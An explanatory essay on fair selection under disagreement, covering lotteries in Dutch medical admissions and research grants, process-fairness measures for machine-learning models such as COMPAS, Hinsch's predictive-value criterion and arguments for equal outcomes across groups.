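The best-known philosophical argument for lotteries comes from John Broome. He explains fairness in terms of claims, which are reasons to give people something because we owe it to them, not just because it would do some good. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) sets out Broome's theory that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get equal amounts.

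Suppose B and C have equal claims to the one award left. Giving it to neither would be perfectly fair in Broome's sense. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that people who get the same amount have been treated fairly "however large or small the amount may be", and adds that any duty to satisfy claims must rest on other grounds.

 

The committee still has good reasons to give the award to somebody rather than waste it. Broome's compromise is a lottery, in which one applicant gets the award and the other at least has a chance of it. Broome regards that chance as a surrogate for satisfying that applicant's claim. If the committee just picked B, C's claim would count for nothing. If there is no right answer about B and C, the lottery is also pure procedural justice.

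One objection is that equal chances don't give people equal shares. After the toss, B has the money and C has nothing, and having had a chance doesn't help C pay any bills. This may show that chances should count only when no available outcome is fairer than another. On that stricter view, the committee could still toss a coin between B and C, but it couldn't give D the same chance as A if A's claim is stronger.

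The main trouble with the equal lottery among all four is that D has a one-in-three chance of winning an award when A doesn't, even though supporters of both scores agree that A did better. Only two of the six possible pairs, A with B and A with C, match what either side would have chosen. Both sides therefore have reason to reject a compromise that was meant to respect their views.

A committee might also draw lots to avoid responsibility for judging. It would never have to say whether unequal schooling should count, and it might ignore records that could show whether the test underestimates students like B. But the Dutch professor of medical education Olle ten Cate argues in *Rationales for a Lottery Among the Qualified to Select Medical Trainees* (2021) that when the differences between qualified applicants are spurious, it may be unethical to suggest that a selection process can identify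 the most suitable ones. Both worries seem right, and which one applies depends on whether the committee has looked for a good reason to prefer one applicant and found none.

### Weighted and partial lotteries

One way to take account of differences is to give people with stronger claims a better chance. If claims were proportional to scores, the four applicants would have these chances of an award:

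| Basis for the weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 57% | 50% | 50% | 43% |
| Adjusted score | 53% | 53% | 47% | 47% |

The dispute over the 10 points matters much less in the lottery. When the committee picked the top scorers, switching from the raw to the adjusted score raised B's chance from ½ to 1. In the lottery, the same switch raises B's chance by about 3 percentage points.

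The right weights are hard to find. Suppose anyone could score 50 by guessing, so that only marks above 50 count. The chances then become 75%, 50%, 50% and 25%. A's lead over D grows from 14 percentage points to 50, although nobody has changed their mind about the applicants. The principle that chances should be proportional to claims doesn't specify the mark from which the committee should start counting.

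Another option is a partial lottery, in which the committee gives A an award, rejects D and tosses a coin between B and C. This fits the agreement that nobody ranks above A or below D. But it isn't neutral, because the same rule follows from the raw metric. Supporters of the adjusted score think B is A's equal and shouldn't have to depend on a coin toss.

The committee could instead toss a coin to choose which score to use. If the toss picks the raw score, A gets an award and a second toss decides between B and C. If it picks the adjusted score, A and B get the awards. B then has a ¾ chance of an award and C has a ¼ chance, while A is sure to win and D is sure to lose. This treats the two sides evenly, but it breaks the formula on both metrics. The committee can either satisfy the formula on both metrics or respect the ranking of A above D, but not both.

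### Medical school places in the Netherlands

The Netherlands used a weighted lottery to allocate medical school places for about forty years. In the 1970s, the government limited the number of places and held a draw among applicants with the right school-leaving qualifications. Outstanding exam results tripled an applicant's chances compared with a bare pass, according to ten Cate, and about a third of applicants got in. Those who lost could enter again in each of the next two years.

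Opinion turned against the system after an outstanding school-leaver lost the draw three times. *The Costs of Affirmative Action* (Scheer, Hekkelman and Kattenberg, 2024) gives the applicant's average mark as 9.6 out of 10. Such a case was bound to happen eventually, because even if the best applicants had a two-in-three chance in each draw, one in 27 would lose three times running. From 1999 the government admitted everyone with an average above 8, and soon afterwards it let medical schools choose up to half of their students themselves. By 2017 it had banned lotteries. A member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, later recalled the complaint that lotteries relied too much on "dom toeval", or dumb chance, and too little on ability and motivation.

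Mulder and colleagues (2022), in *Selection for health professions education leads to increased inequality of opportunity*, followed Dutch 16-year-olds from three years into medicine, dentistry, pharmacy and clinical technology. In the earliest group, when lotteries still filled at least half of the places, women and applicants from the wealthiest tenth of households had higher odds of admission. This was still true once selection filled every place. By then, applicants with a parent in a health profession also had 27% higher odds, and those with a Turkish, Moroccan, Surinamese or Dutch Caribbean background had 28% lower odds.

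Other things may have changed between those years, so selection may account for only part of the difference. Mulder and colleagues also deny that a lottery would make students representative of the population. Most of the loss of diversity happens much earlier, when schools sort pupils into different tracks at about age 12, and a lottery can't admit people who never apply.

The Dutch parliament made admission lotteries legal again from September 2023. A government paper to the Tweede Kamer cites falling diversity in programmes such as medicine as one reason. Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?* reports that by mid-2026 the medical programmes at Groningen, Amsterdam and Nijmegen admitted students by an unweighted lottery, in which top marks give no advantage. Utrecht filled 80% of its places by lot, and the other four programmes selected all their students without a lottery.

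Marieke Schuurmans, a vice dean at Groningen's medical centre, told the magazine that many applicants are suitable and nobody knows which of them will become good doctors. A school can predict who will graduate, but she doubts that graduating is the training's most important result. Still, instead of a pure lottery, she would prefer to reserve places for local applicants, who are more likely to stay and work in the region, and for people from underrepresented backgrounds.

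Scheer and colleagues estimated how much is lost by choosing students by lottery. They used records of students admitted through the weighted lottery between 2000 and 2004 to simulate 5,000 applicants competing for 3,000 places. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each selection method and averaged the results.

| Way of choosing students | Graduated within six years | Had a migration background |
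|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery | 55.7% | 20.2% |
| Lottery weighted by grades | 58.7% | 19.1% |
| Prediction from grades | 63.9% | 17.5% |
| Prediction from grades and personal background | 65.0% | 11.7% |
| The same prediction, with the migrant share set at 20% | 64.4% | 20.0% |

In the simulation, setting the migrant share and then choosing the applicants most likely to graduate produced almost the same diversity as an equal lottery, and about 260 more graduates a year. This is strong evidence against using a lottery merely to make the student body more diverse, but weaker evidence against Schuurmans, because the simulation treats graduating on time as the goal. Scheer and colleagues ask whether students who graduate on time make good doctors. The best predictions also used applicants' age, gender, migration background and parents' income, which many people would not want a medical school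 to consider.

There is less evidence that selection produces better doctors. Dilaver and Freriksen, in *Student selection blessing or threat*, found that selected students on a Dutch biomedical programme were more likely than lottery entrants to earn at least 45 of their 60 first-year credits. But ten Cate described the research on medical schools as inconclusive overall and knew of no reported differences after graduation.

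The simulation also illustrates how lotteries can produce useful evidence, an advantage that has nothing to do with claims. Among applicants with similar grades, luck alone decided who got in, so the admitted students' results are a good guide to how the rejected applicants would have done. A school that admits only the applicants it rates highest can't learn this. Scheer and colleagues suggest admitting a small percentage of students at random each year to keep the predictions up to date. Similarly, if the awards committee's members disagree about whether the test underestimates students like B, a few years of drawing lots would help them find out, and they could use what they learn to judge later candidates.

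### Research grants

Research funders have tried partial lotteries, usually because reviewers can identify the very good and the very bad proposals but can't reliably rank the ones in between. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council used one in its Pushing the Frontiers scheme, where a panel funded the best proposals, rejected the weakest and left a middle band to a draw. UKRI (2025), the council's parent body, analysed 606 applications and 112 awards and found that differences in success rates by age, disability, ethnicity and sex were typically about half as large as in the council's earlier schemes.

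Chance alone could explain that improvement, and the council had changed several other things at the same time. Some of the draws also came out about as favourably as they could have. UKRI noted a more basic limit, which is that panels disproportionately scored proposals from underrepresented groups as uncompetitive, so those proposals never reached the draw.

The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has used a simpler system for its small grants since 2022. Its Fellows decide which proposals are good enough, about 60% pass, and a lottery decides among those. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) gives these figures:

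| Background of researchers | Applications before | Awards before | Applications after | Awards after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 11% | 19% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 2% | 4% | 3% |

Asian and Black researchers both won a larger share of the awards, mainly because they made up a larger share of the applicants. The gap between their share of applications and their share of awards stayed at 2 percentage points for Asian researchers and 1 for Black researchers. An equal draw doesn't favour anyone who enters it, so any lasting gap must come from the Fellows' decisions about which proposals are good enough.

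The lottery seems to have encouraged people to apply. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the small grants with two of the Academy's fellowship schemes. They found that the change brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Perhaps people who expected reviewers to overlook them thought a draw would give them a better chance. The Academy's chief executive said in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that rejected applicants were more accepting of the result. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it is too early to know how the research will turn out.

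In both schemes, people still have to agree on who enters the lottery. If the awards committee set a pass mark of 70, D would qualify on the adjusted score but not on the raw one, so people who disagree about the 10 points would also disagree about whether D passes.

### Chance in algorithms and trials

A lottery can also protect people from being turned away everywhere for the same reason. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by a single algorithm usually isn't a serious moral problem in itself. It becomes one when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, and so shut the same person out of a wide range of opportunities.

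Suppose ten employers each use a screening system that wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular suitable applicant is about one in ten million. If they all buy the same system, the chance is one in five. Each employer is as accurate as before, but they now all wrongly reject the same people. Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness, so that someone whom one employer rejects has a chance with the next.

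Jain, Creel and Wilson went further in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024). They argue that allocating scarce goods fairly by machine learning often requires randomness, because always choosing the people with the highest predicted scores does not properly account for everyone else's claims. Their argument is close to Broome's and has the same difficulty with weights. It is most persuasive when the predictions are too uncertain to separate people, because an employer then loses little by drawing lots among them.

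Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, arrive at lotteries without assuming that people disagree about who is similar. They suppose there is a fact about what each person deserves, such as whether a defendant is innocent. They count a procedure as fair between two groups if equally deserving people in both have the same chance of each result. They then ask whether a procedure that makes mistakes could be fair between all possible groups.

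A court might try 100 innocent people, convict 10 because the evidence happens to look bad for them, and acquit the other 90. It may treat men and women equally, and rich and poor. But if we group the defendants by whether their evidence looks bad, everyone in one group is convicted and everyone in the other goes free, although all are innocent. The same argument works for any procedure that makes mistakes and whose results depend entirely on facts about the case. Cangiotti and Loi prove that an imperfect procedure can be fair between all possible groups only if it includes chance or gives everyone the same result.

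If the court tossed a coin only in doubtful cases, innocent people who happened to have misleading evidence against them would still go to prison more often than other innocent people. Tossing a coin in every case would remove that difference, but the guilty would then have the same chance of acquittal as the innocent.

One objection is that grouping people by the evidence isn't arbitrary, because those who look guilty are more likely to be guilty. Cangiotti and Loi reply that sex might be correlated with guilt too, and most people would still think it unfair to convict someone on that basis. They don't recommend trial by coin toss. They think the proof shows that we need a separate theory of which groups matter, since a group can't matter merely because its members share something other than what they deserve. The awards committee would need such a theory to explain why going to a poorly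 funded school should count more than having a headache on the day of the test.

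## Can a decision be fair because of the facts it uses and how it uses them?

With a lottery, the committee doesn't have to decide which differences between applicants matter. Most institutions want to use what they know about people, so they have to decide which facts count. In machine learning, process fairness means judging a model, the formula a computer works out from past cases, by the facts it uses and how it uses them. A bank's model could approve men and women at the same rate and still fail this test, for example by taking into account the illnesses of applicants' parents.

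### Leaving out protected traits

The simplest approach is to keep protected traits out of the decision. These are characteristics, such as race, sex and religion, that the law singles out because people have suffered discrimination over them. A model that never receives an applicant's sex seems unable to discriminate by sex. Computer scientists call this policy "fairness through unawareness". The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch notes that Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, leaves gender out of its scoring. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026), he argues that the policy rests on a mistaken idea of discrimination.

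Its main practical weakness is that other facts can stand in for the missing one. Suppose 200 past applicants had the same test score, 100 from well-funded schools and 100 from poorly funded ones. In each district, the committee gave awards to 60% of those from well-funded schools and 20% of those from poorly funded schools. The university now trains a model to imitate these decisions, using records that include the applicant's district but not the type of school. Of the applicants from poorly funded schools, 90 live in the north of the city and 10 in the south. For those from well-funded schools, the numbers are reversed.

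In these records, 24% of northern applicants and 56% of southern applicants won awards, so the model gives northerners a lower chance. With the school deleted, it gives applicants from poorly funded schools a 27% chance on average and the others 53%. The gap has shrunk from 40 percentage points to about 26, but adding a few more facts of this kind, such as parents' occupations, could bring back most of the other 14 or so. The university could delete the district too, but Hinsch points out that any dataset with enough relevant information will almost inevitably contain countless stand-ins for every protected trait.

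Leaving out a trait can also harm the people this is meant to protect. Hinsch observes that women cause fewer traffic accidents than men on average but pay the same for car insurance when insurers ignore gender. In the awards example, a committee that doesn't know which school an applicant went to can't add the 10 points that would help B.

A list of protected traits also doesn't show which other facts are fair to use. Hinsch notes that the usual lists omit social background, educational record and lifestyle, which cause a good deal of disadvantage. On the other hand, insurers may charge young drivers more, even though age is often on the list.

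### Asking people which facts are fair to use

The computer scientist Nina Grgić-Hlača and several colleagues proposed asking people instead. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. Of these, 196 were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 380 came from a panel that roughly matched the US population in gender, education and politics.

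Participants read that judges in a Florida county were using a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. The survey described ten kinds of fact that the program used, each with a sample question, such as "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?" Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that it was fair to use each kind. They also rated each kind on eight properties that the researchers had drawn from law, philosophy and social science.

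| Property | What participants judged |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether anyone can assess the fact reliably |
| Relevance | Whether it is relevant to the decision |
| Privacy | Whether it is private |
| Volitionality | Whether a person can change it by choice |
| Causing the outcome | Whether it can cause someone to breach bail |
| Vicious cycle | Whether using it can cause a vicious cycle |
| Unequal results | Whether using it can harm legally protected groups |
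| Link to a group | Whether belonging to a protected group can cause it |

Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and 94% the defendant's own criminal record. They agreed much less about everything else. Approval was 68% for drug use, 26% for the criminal records of family and friends, and 21% for education and behaviour at school, while 46% thought it fair to use personality and 44% thought it unfair. More than half of the workers rejected five of the ten kinds of fact, although none of the ten is a protected trait. The panel agreed even less than the workers did.

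To find out why people disagreed, the researchers looked for a single formula that could use a person's ratings of the eight properties to predict whether that person would call a fact fair. The formula was right about 88% of the time for the workers and 87% for the panel. Relevance had the strongest effect, and each extra point multiplied the odds of a "fair" answer by about 2.5. The two properties that concern protected groups had no significant effect. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people mostly use a fact's properties to judge its fairness in the same way, but disagree about the properties, especially about what causes what.

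That would be good news, because better data could settle some disagreements about causes. But calling a fact "relevant" may itself be a moral judgement. Someone who thinks it wrong to hold a friend's arrests against a defendant might well answer that those arrests are irrelevant to the decision. In that case, the formula predicts a moral judgement from the same judgement in different words, and better data wouldn't settle the dispute.

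### What approved facts cost in accuracy

In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues used an earlier, smaller survey to measure what is lost by choosing models that more people consider fair. They defined a model's process fairness as the share of people who think it fair to use every fact the model uses. They asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers about nine facts in ProPublica's records of Florida defendants, then trained a model on each of the 512 possible combinations.

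| Model | Correct predictions | People who accept every fact used |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | 55.6% | 100% |
| Number of past offences only | 63.0% | 95% |
| Most accurate combination | 68.1% | 12% |

The best model without age, gender or race was right 64.5% of the time, 3.6 percentage points less than the best model overall. A model that uses no facts and makes the same prediction for everybody was right 55.6% of the time, so the facts improved accuracy by at most 12.5 points. Removing age, gender and race loses more than a quarter of this improvement, and using only past offences loses about two-fifths.

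The model with no facts also shows a weakness in the measure. It gets a perfect score for process fairness because nobody can object to a fact it doesn't use, much as a university that rejects everyone satisfies individual fairness. Adding a fact can never raise the score, however useful the fact is.

For some participants, whether a fact was fair to use also depended partly on the results of using it. Only 21% thought it fair to use race, but 42% did if using it made the predictions more accurate, and 17% did if using it made black people more likely to get a high-risk rating.

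Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues ran a follow-up with 200 workers for each of two datasets in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), adding records of people whom New York police had stopped and searched. In both datasets, the models that most people accepted also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. The researchers found that the accepted facts correlated very little with race in these records, and warned that high process fairness may not bring equal outcomes where accepted facts do correlate with race. The applicants' districts in the awards example are such a case. Most people might accept a district as an ordinary part of an address, but using it brings back most of the gap between schools.

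### How political views affect the answers

In the 2018 follow-up, very conservative workers rated the facts as fairer to use than very liberal workers did. Liberal workers' approval also fell further when they learned that a fact would increase racial disparity.

A later paper, *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* by Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, surveyed 329 Americans in December 2021 on how fair it is to use eight of the facts in ProPublica's records. Ratings were 0.236 points higher out of 7 for each step along a five-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative", a difference of about one point between the two ends. Age, gender, race and education had no significant effect on average ratings. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than people who hadn't.

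People with different politics ranked the facts in nearly the same order. Liberals and conservatives could therefore probably agree on which facts a court should drop first, and argue mainly about where to stop. But if a fact averages 3.6 among very liberal people and 4.6 among very conservative people, it falls on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint for the two groups, so the result of a vote on whether to use it will depend on who votes.

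### Whether a vote on facts settles who is similar

A vote can rule out facts that hardly anyone would defend using, but approving a fact doesn't settle how a model should use it. Suppose everyone on the awards committee agrees that it may consider the type of school. Supporters of the adjusted score expect this to help B. But a model that imitates the past decisions described above would use the type of school to put B further behind, because those decisions favoured well-funded schools.

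People may also approve of using a fact only in combination with another. A member might think it fair to use test scores only if the committee also knows which school each applicant went to. The member can't express this view on a ballot that lists the facts one at a time.

So a vote on facts mostly turns the dispute about similarity into one about facts. Members who disagreed about whether B is like C will now disagree about whether the school may count, in which direction and by how much. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) makes the related criticism that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' earlier definition covers a model's inputs but leaves out the logic that turns them into predictions.

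### Comparing a model's reasons across groups

Newer measures try to capture that logic by estimating how much each fact contributed to a person's score. One way to do this is called integrated gradients. It starts from a reference person, often an average of many people, and turns that person into the applicant in small steps. At each step, a computer works out how sensitive the score is to each fact. The contribution of one fact is then

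(applicant's value − reference value) × average sensitivity of the score to that fact along the way.

The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference person's. When researchers write about a model's "reasoning", they mean this pattern of contributions.

Gideon Popoola and John Sheppard, computer scientists at Montana State University, proposed two measures of this kind in 2026. Their paper *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* deals with credit, and its measure has five steps.

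1. Experts list the facts that ought to determine who gets credit, such as income and debts.
2. A computer matches each applicant with the real person from the other group who is closest on those facts and has the same recorded outcome.
3. It calculates the contributions for both people from the same reference person, the average of those who share the applicant's group and outcome.
4. It rescales each set of contributions to the same overall length, so that only the proportions matter.
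5. It measures the distance between the two sets and halves it. A result of 0 means the same proportions, and 1 means exactly opposite contributions.

The clearest results come from records of American mortgage applications in 2024, with white applicants as one group and everyone else as the other. Popoola and Sheppard trained models in several ways and measured the gaps between the groups in error rates and explanations.

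| How they trained the model | Error-rate gap | Average explanation gap | Same prediction, different reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.006 | 0.360 | 50.7% |
| Penalty for unequal error rates | 0.005 | 0.362 | 51.5% |
| Against a second model that tries to guess the group | 0.005 | 0.359 | 52.7% |
| Penalties for unequal explanations and error rates | 0.008 | 0.159 | 1.0% |

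In the first three models the error rates were almost equal, yet about half of the applicants got the same prediction as their match for what the paper counts as different reasons. A check on error rates alone would have missed this. With the new penalty, the share fell to about 1%. (The paper's text puts the last model's explanation gap at 0.26 instead of 0.159, but either figure is lower than the others.)

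Results from an older set of 1,000 German credit records are weaker evidence that equal outcomes can have different reasons behind them, although the effect looks larger. Under three common methods for making models fairer, about 90% of people got the same prediction as their match but for different reasons. Those models still had error-rate gaps between men and women of 0.18 to 0.34, so their outcomes were not equal.

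The other measure compares two explanations of the same person's score, without matching people. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) explain the score first from the average member of one group with the same outcome, then from the average member of the other group with that outcome. They treat the model's reasons as dependent on the group if the two explanations differ. On the COMPAS data, five models had the same error-rate gap of 0.023 and the same overall performance, but their explanation gaps ranged from 0.034 to 0.193. Across 140 trained models and four datasets, the error-rate gap accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the explanation gap.

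The COMPAS figures need some caution because one of the facts used in the newer study may have revealed the outcome the models were supposed to predict. These models scored 0.967 out of 1 on F1, a common measure of how well a model predicts, whereas the best model in the 2016 study was right only 68% of the time on records from the same source.

### What explanations can reveal about a model

Explanations can reveal unfairness that approval rates don't show. A lender might judge men mainly by their credit history and women mainly by their time in a job, while approving equal numbers of both. Because the credit measure compares individuals, it can also identify particular applicants, who could then ask the lender to explain the difference.

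But a model that applies one formula to everyone can also produce different explanations. Suppose the committee adds an applicant's test mark to their interview mark, and the reference person has 70 on each. One applicant has 80 on the test and 72 in the interview, and their match from the other kind of school has 72 and 80. Both are 12 points ahead of the reference person, but the test contributes 10 of those points for the first applicant and 2 for the match. Their explanations would be 0.55 apart on the credit measure, which is about the average for the ordinary models in the German data.

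Popoola and Sheppard recognise that such differences can remain, and say closer matches make them smaller. But in the German data they matched people on only seven of the 20 recorded facts, so a pair could differ widely on the rest. They also give no cut-off for how far apart two explanations must be to count as different reasons. The finding that half of the mortgage applicants were affected is therefore less definite than it sounds.

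The choice of reference person also affects how much each fact seems to contribute to a decision. In an example from the credit paper, one group has an average income of $50,000 and the other $55,000. An applicant with $60,000 is $10,000 above the first average and $5,000 above the second, so income seems to contribute twice as much when measured from the first, even if the model gives every dollar the same weight. The credit paper avoids this problem by using a single reference person for each pair. The COMPAS comparison uses two, so part of its explanation gap may come from differences between the groups' averages rather than from how the model treats people.

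Popoola and Sheppard also suggest that making explanations consistent naturally promotes equal outcomes. Their main evidence is a model they trained on the German data to give accurate predictions and consistent explanations, with no penalty for unequal error rates. Its error-rate gap was 0 and its F1 score was 0.8235. But 700 of the 1,000 people in the data are good credit risks, and a model that approved everybody would get exactly these two figures. The model may therefore have achieved equality only by approving every applicant.

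A more basic limit is that experts must choose a similarity metric before anyone can use the measure. If they match applicants on raw scores, B's match is C. A model that adds 10 points for B's school will then seem to judge B by a different standard, and supporters of the raw score will call that hidden bias. If the experts match on adjusted scores, B's match is A, and supporters of the adjusted score will say the 10 points make the two comparable. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that a different list of facts may produce different matches and different scores.

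Consistent reasons can also be bad ones. A bank that gave everyone's star sign the same weight would score well on the measure. Explanations are therefore most useful for checking how an institution applies a standard it has already defended, and much less useful for choosing the standard.

### Hinsch's single test

Hinsch thinks that the fairness of a computer's prediction doesn't depend on a list of acceptable facts. He argues that when people select others without statistics, the relevant facts are those that help bring about what the selector wants, such as job experience. In statistical prediction, a fact is relevant if it helps predict the target, whether or not it causes it. On this view, even gender may be relevant. Many people would disagree, since 58% of participants in the 2016 survey thought it unfair to use race even if it made predictions more accurate.

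Hinsch accepts that people who are equally good candidates on the relevant criteria should get equal treatment. For predictions, he takes this to mean that members of every group should face the same risk of being misjudged. He argues that only one formal criterion, equal predictive values across groups, measures that risk properly. A predictive value is the share of predictions of a given kind that turn out to be correct. If a bank predicts that 100 women will fail to repay and 60 of them do, the predictive value for women is 60%, and it should be about 60% for men too.

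The main alternative is to compare error rates, such as the share of reliable borrowers whom the bank wrongly flags. Hinsch objects to using them as the test for two reasons. First, the bank can't apply this rate directly to a new applicant, because it doesn't yet know whether the applicant is reliable. It does know whether it has flagged the applicant, and a sound estimate should use all the available information. Second, unequal error rates may come from a model that predicts badly for one group or from a difference in how often the groups repay, and Hinsch argues that one has to look at predictive values to tell which.

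If he is right, a procedure can be fair even when different base rates make equal predictive values and equal error rates incompatible, because only equal predictive values are essential. He also sees a practical advantage in this view. If both measures were equally good, companies could choose whichever suited their finances, which he calls "fairness shopping".

Hinsch is less convincing about people who know more than the institution does. He imagines an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb. The passenger can work out his risk of a false alarm from the error rate for innocent people, while the security staff, who don't know he is innocent, will estimate it differently. Hinsch replies that officials can't be required to always act on what passengers know about themselves. That seems right when an official is deciding whether to search someone. But the system's designers know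 in advance that both groups will contain innocent people, and can ask how often it will stop the innocent members of each. The passenger's complaint makes sense at that stage, even though nobody yet knows who is innocent.

### Who chose the target?

Equal predictive values can be only as fair as the thing being predicted. Hinsch assumes that the target is something the bank or employer may reasonably consider. Suppose a court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its records contain only new arrests. It flags 100 people in each of two groups, and police later arrest 60 from each. If the police catch everyone who reoffends in the first group but only three-quarters of those in the second, then 60 of the people flagged in the first group and 80 in the second have reoffended, so the predictive values are equal for arrests but not for crime.

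Better records could correct that mistake, but they can't settle a disagreement about purpose. A model that predicts who will get the highest marks at university and one that predicts who will improve most could be equally reliable for applicants from both kinds of school, yet C might rank higher under one and B under the other. Fleisher's imagined university is a harder case, because its predictions are accurate only as a result of the racism that holds black students back. If those predictions are equally accurate for every group, they satisfy Hinsch's criterion.

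The best reply is that Hinsch never meant this criterion to justify the target. He treats a legitimate purpose as a requirement of procedural fairness separate from equal treatment. He also requires that the burdens on individuals be proportionate and that the results fit a just distribution across society. A court that carelessly used arrests as a substitute for crime could fail the requirement of legitimate purpose, and the university could fail that of just distribution, even if their predictive values were equal.

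This answers the charge that Hinsch would approve of any accurate model, but it makes the single criterion much weaker. The criterion tests the rule-applying procedure once someone has chosen a legitimate target. It can't be used to choose between two legitimate targets, and somebody has to make that choice in the case of B and C. Hinsch leaves it to informed common sense and, ultimately, a fair political process to decide how large a burden is acceptable. The committee seems to need a similar process to choose its target, with people from both B's and C's schools taking part.

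## Why might the same disagreement favour equal outcomes across groups?

People who can't agree whether B is more like A or C could look at how each group does instead of comparing individuals. Under statistical parity, which means equal success rates, a committee would give one award to each kind of school, and it can do that without deciding whether the 10 points belong in the score.

The case for parity rests on three claims. Groups should have equal outcomes unless people agree on a difference that justifies a gap. A gap is evidence that the groups had unequal opportunities or that someone measured them badly. And outsiders can count results even when they can't discover the committee's motives or agree on a metric.

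### Equality as the default

Nobody on the awards committee thinks that going to a well-funded school is itself a reason to win. If both awards go to A and C, the gap between schools needs some other justification. The only one available is the raw score, and half the committee rejects it as a way of comparing students from different kinds of school. Without a justification that both sides accept, the committee should default to equal outcomes across groups.

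The case for equal outcomes can't rely on equality between individuals, because some goods can't be divided equally among them. Stanford University's *Equality of Outcome* gives the example of a charter school with ten applicants for every place, which can't give every child the same result without wasting the places. The school can still make outcomes equal across groups by admitting the same share of applicants from each.

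However, C can use the same argument. If the committee prefers B because of B's school, C loses for a reason that half of the committee rejects. A ban on unexplained losses protects C as much as B, and it leads more naturally to an equal lottery among all four applicants than to parity. Supporters of parity therefore have to add that unexplained gaps between groups are worse than unexplained gaps between individuals. This is plausible when the same group keeps losing, because a long run of losses needs a reason, while a single loss may be bad luck. In the area where the four applicants live, well-funded schools teach a fifth of the students and have produced four-fifths of past winners.

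*Only X%*, an article on equality between the sexes, finds a more modest default in John Stuart Mill's 1869 case against the legal subordination of women. On this reading, people may not impose a disadvantage that they can't justify by their own principles. Mill's liberal opponents failed this test because they believed that nobody should be tied to the position they were born into, yet supported laws that did this to women. They also said that women couldn't do men's work, which would make it pointless to forbid them to try. A committee that praised raw scores but gave an award to a donor's child would fail too, while one that sincerely applied the raw score to everyone would pass, whatever the gap between schools.

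### What a gap is evidence of

In *Defending equality of outcome*, the political theorist Anne Phillips (2004) treats equal outcomes between groups as an indicator that individuals have equal opportunities. If people had the same chances whatever their sex or race, we should expect the groups to do about equally well. This differs from treating equal outcomes as an ideal for individuals, which has few defenders. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought there was nothing to be said for that ideal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*.

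That expectation depends on a premise about ability. Phillips (2000), in *Equality, pluralism, universality*, objects that many egalitarians accept that people are born with very unequal talents and ask only whether the lucky ones deserve their rewards. She thinks this gives far too much credence to successful people who attribute their success to superior talent. She contrasts it with the philosopher Michael Walzer's "democratic wager" that abilities are roughly spread across the population. If he is right, privileges that keep going to the same people must come from unfair social structures.

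The wager is an assumption rather than a finding, and it is little help in judging outcomes when numbers are small. In an equal draw among the four applicants, both awards would go to the same kind of school a third of the time. But if 1,000 applicants from each kind of school entered an equal draw for 200 awards, there would be less than a 1% chance of either kind winning 120 or more, so a gap that large almost certainly has a cause other than chance.

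Identifying the cause is much harder. *Only X%* considers the common complaint that only a small percentage of senior managers are women. Unequal results must come from some earlier inequality, but the results alone can't show where it arose. Employers, or schools before them, may have discriminated, or the groups may differ in themselves or in their circumstances. For most of history, for example, pregnancy and breast-feeding would have limited women's time for other work even if nobody had treated them unfairly. To blame discrimination, one has to rule out the other explanations.

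This is a good objection to treating a gap as proof, but Phillips only needs the gap to be an indicator. A persistent gap gives the university a reason to check whether the test covers topics that some schools can't teach, and whether markers can see which school an applicant attended. The gap gives no reason to stop looking once the university has found the cause. In the dispute over B and C, everyone already knows that the schools are unequal, so they learn nothing new from the gap. They disagree about whether the committee should do anything about an inequality that arose before the applicants applied.

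Chambers (2006), in *Each Outcome is Another Opportunity*, gives a reason to favour equal outcomes. In her example, Jeremy and Jason are equally able and hard-working at 18 and apply to Oxford, which has room only for Jeremy. Jason goes to a less prestigious university. Both get the same class of degree, but a leading company prefers Jeremy because Oxford graduates tend to have better training. Five years later, Jeremy has had better clients and courses, so he is now the better candidate for the next job. By retirement he is far ahead, because each outcome improved his opportunities in the next competition. Similarly, if the awards committee's decisions pass on the effects of unequal schools, the next committee will find a larger difference between A and B, and can say just as fairly that it didn't cause that difference.

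A contributor to Boston Review argues that anyone who wants children to have equal opportunities to develop has a reason to want more equal outcomes among their parents, because advantaged parents find ways to give their children a head start.

Chambers argues that equality of opportunity is inconsistent if it applies only at one moment, such as the start of adulthood, and unworkable if it applies throughout life, partly because it then conflicts with efficiency and incentives. She doesn't conclude that institutions should simply equalise results. Her example also concerns two individuals with similar backgrounds, and equal success rates across groups would not help Jason if he and Jeremy belonged to the same group.

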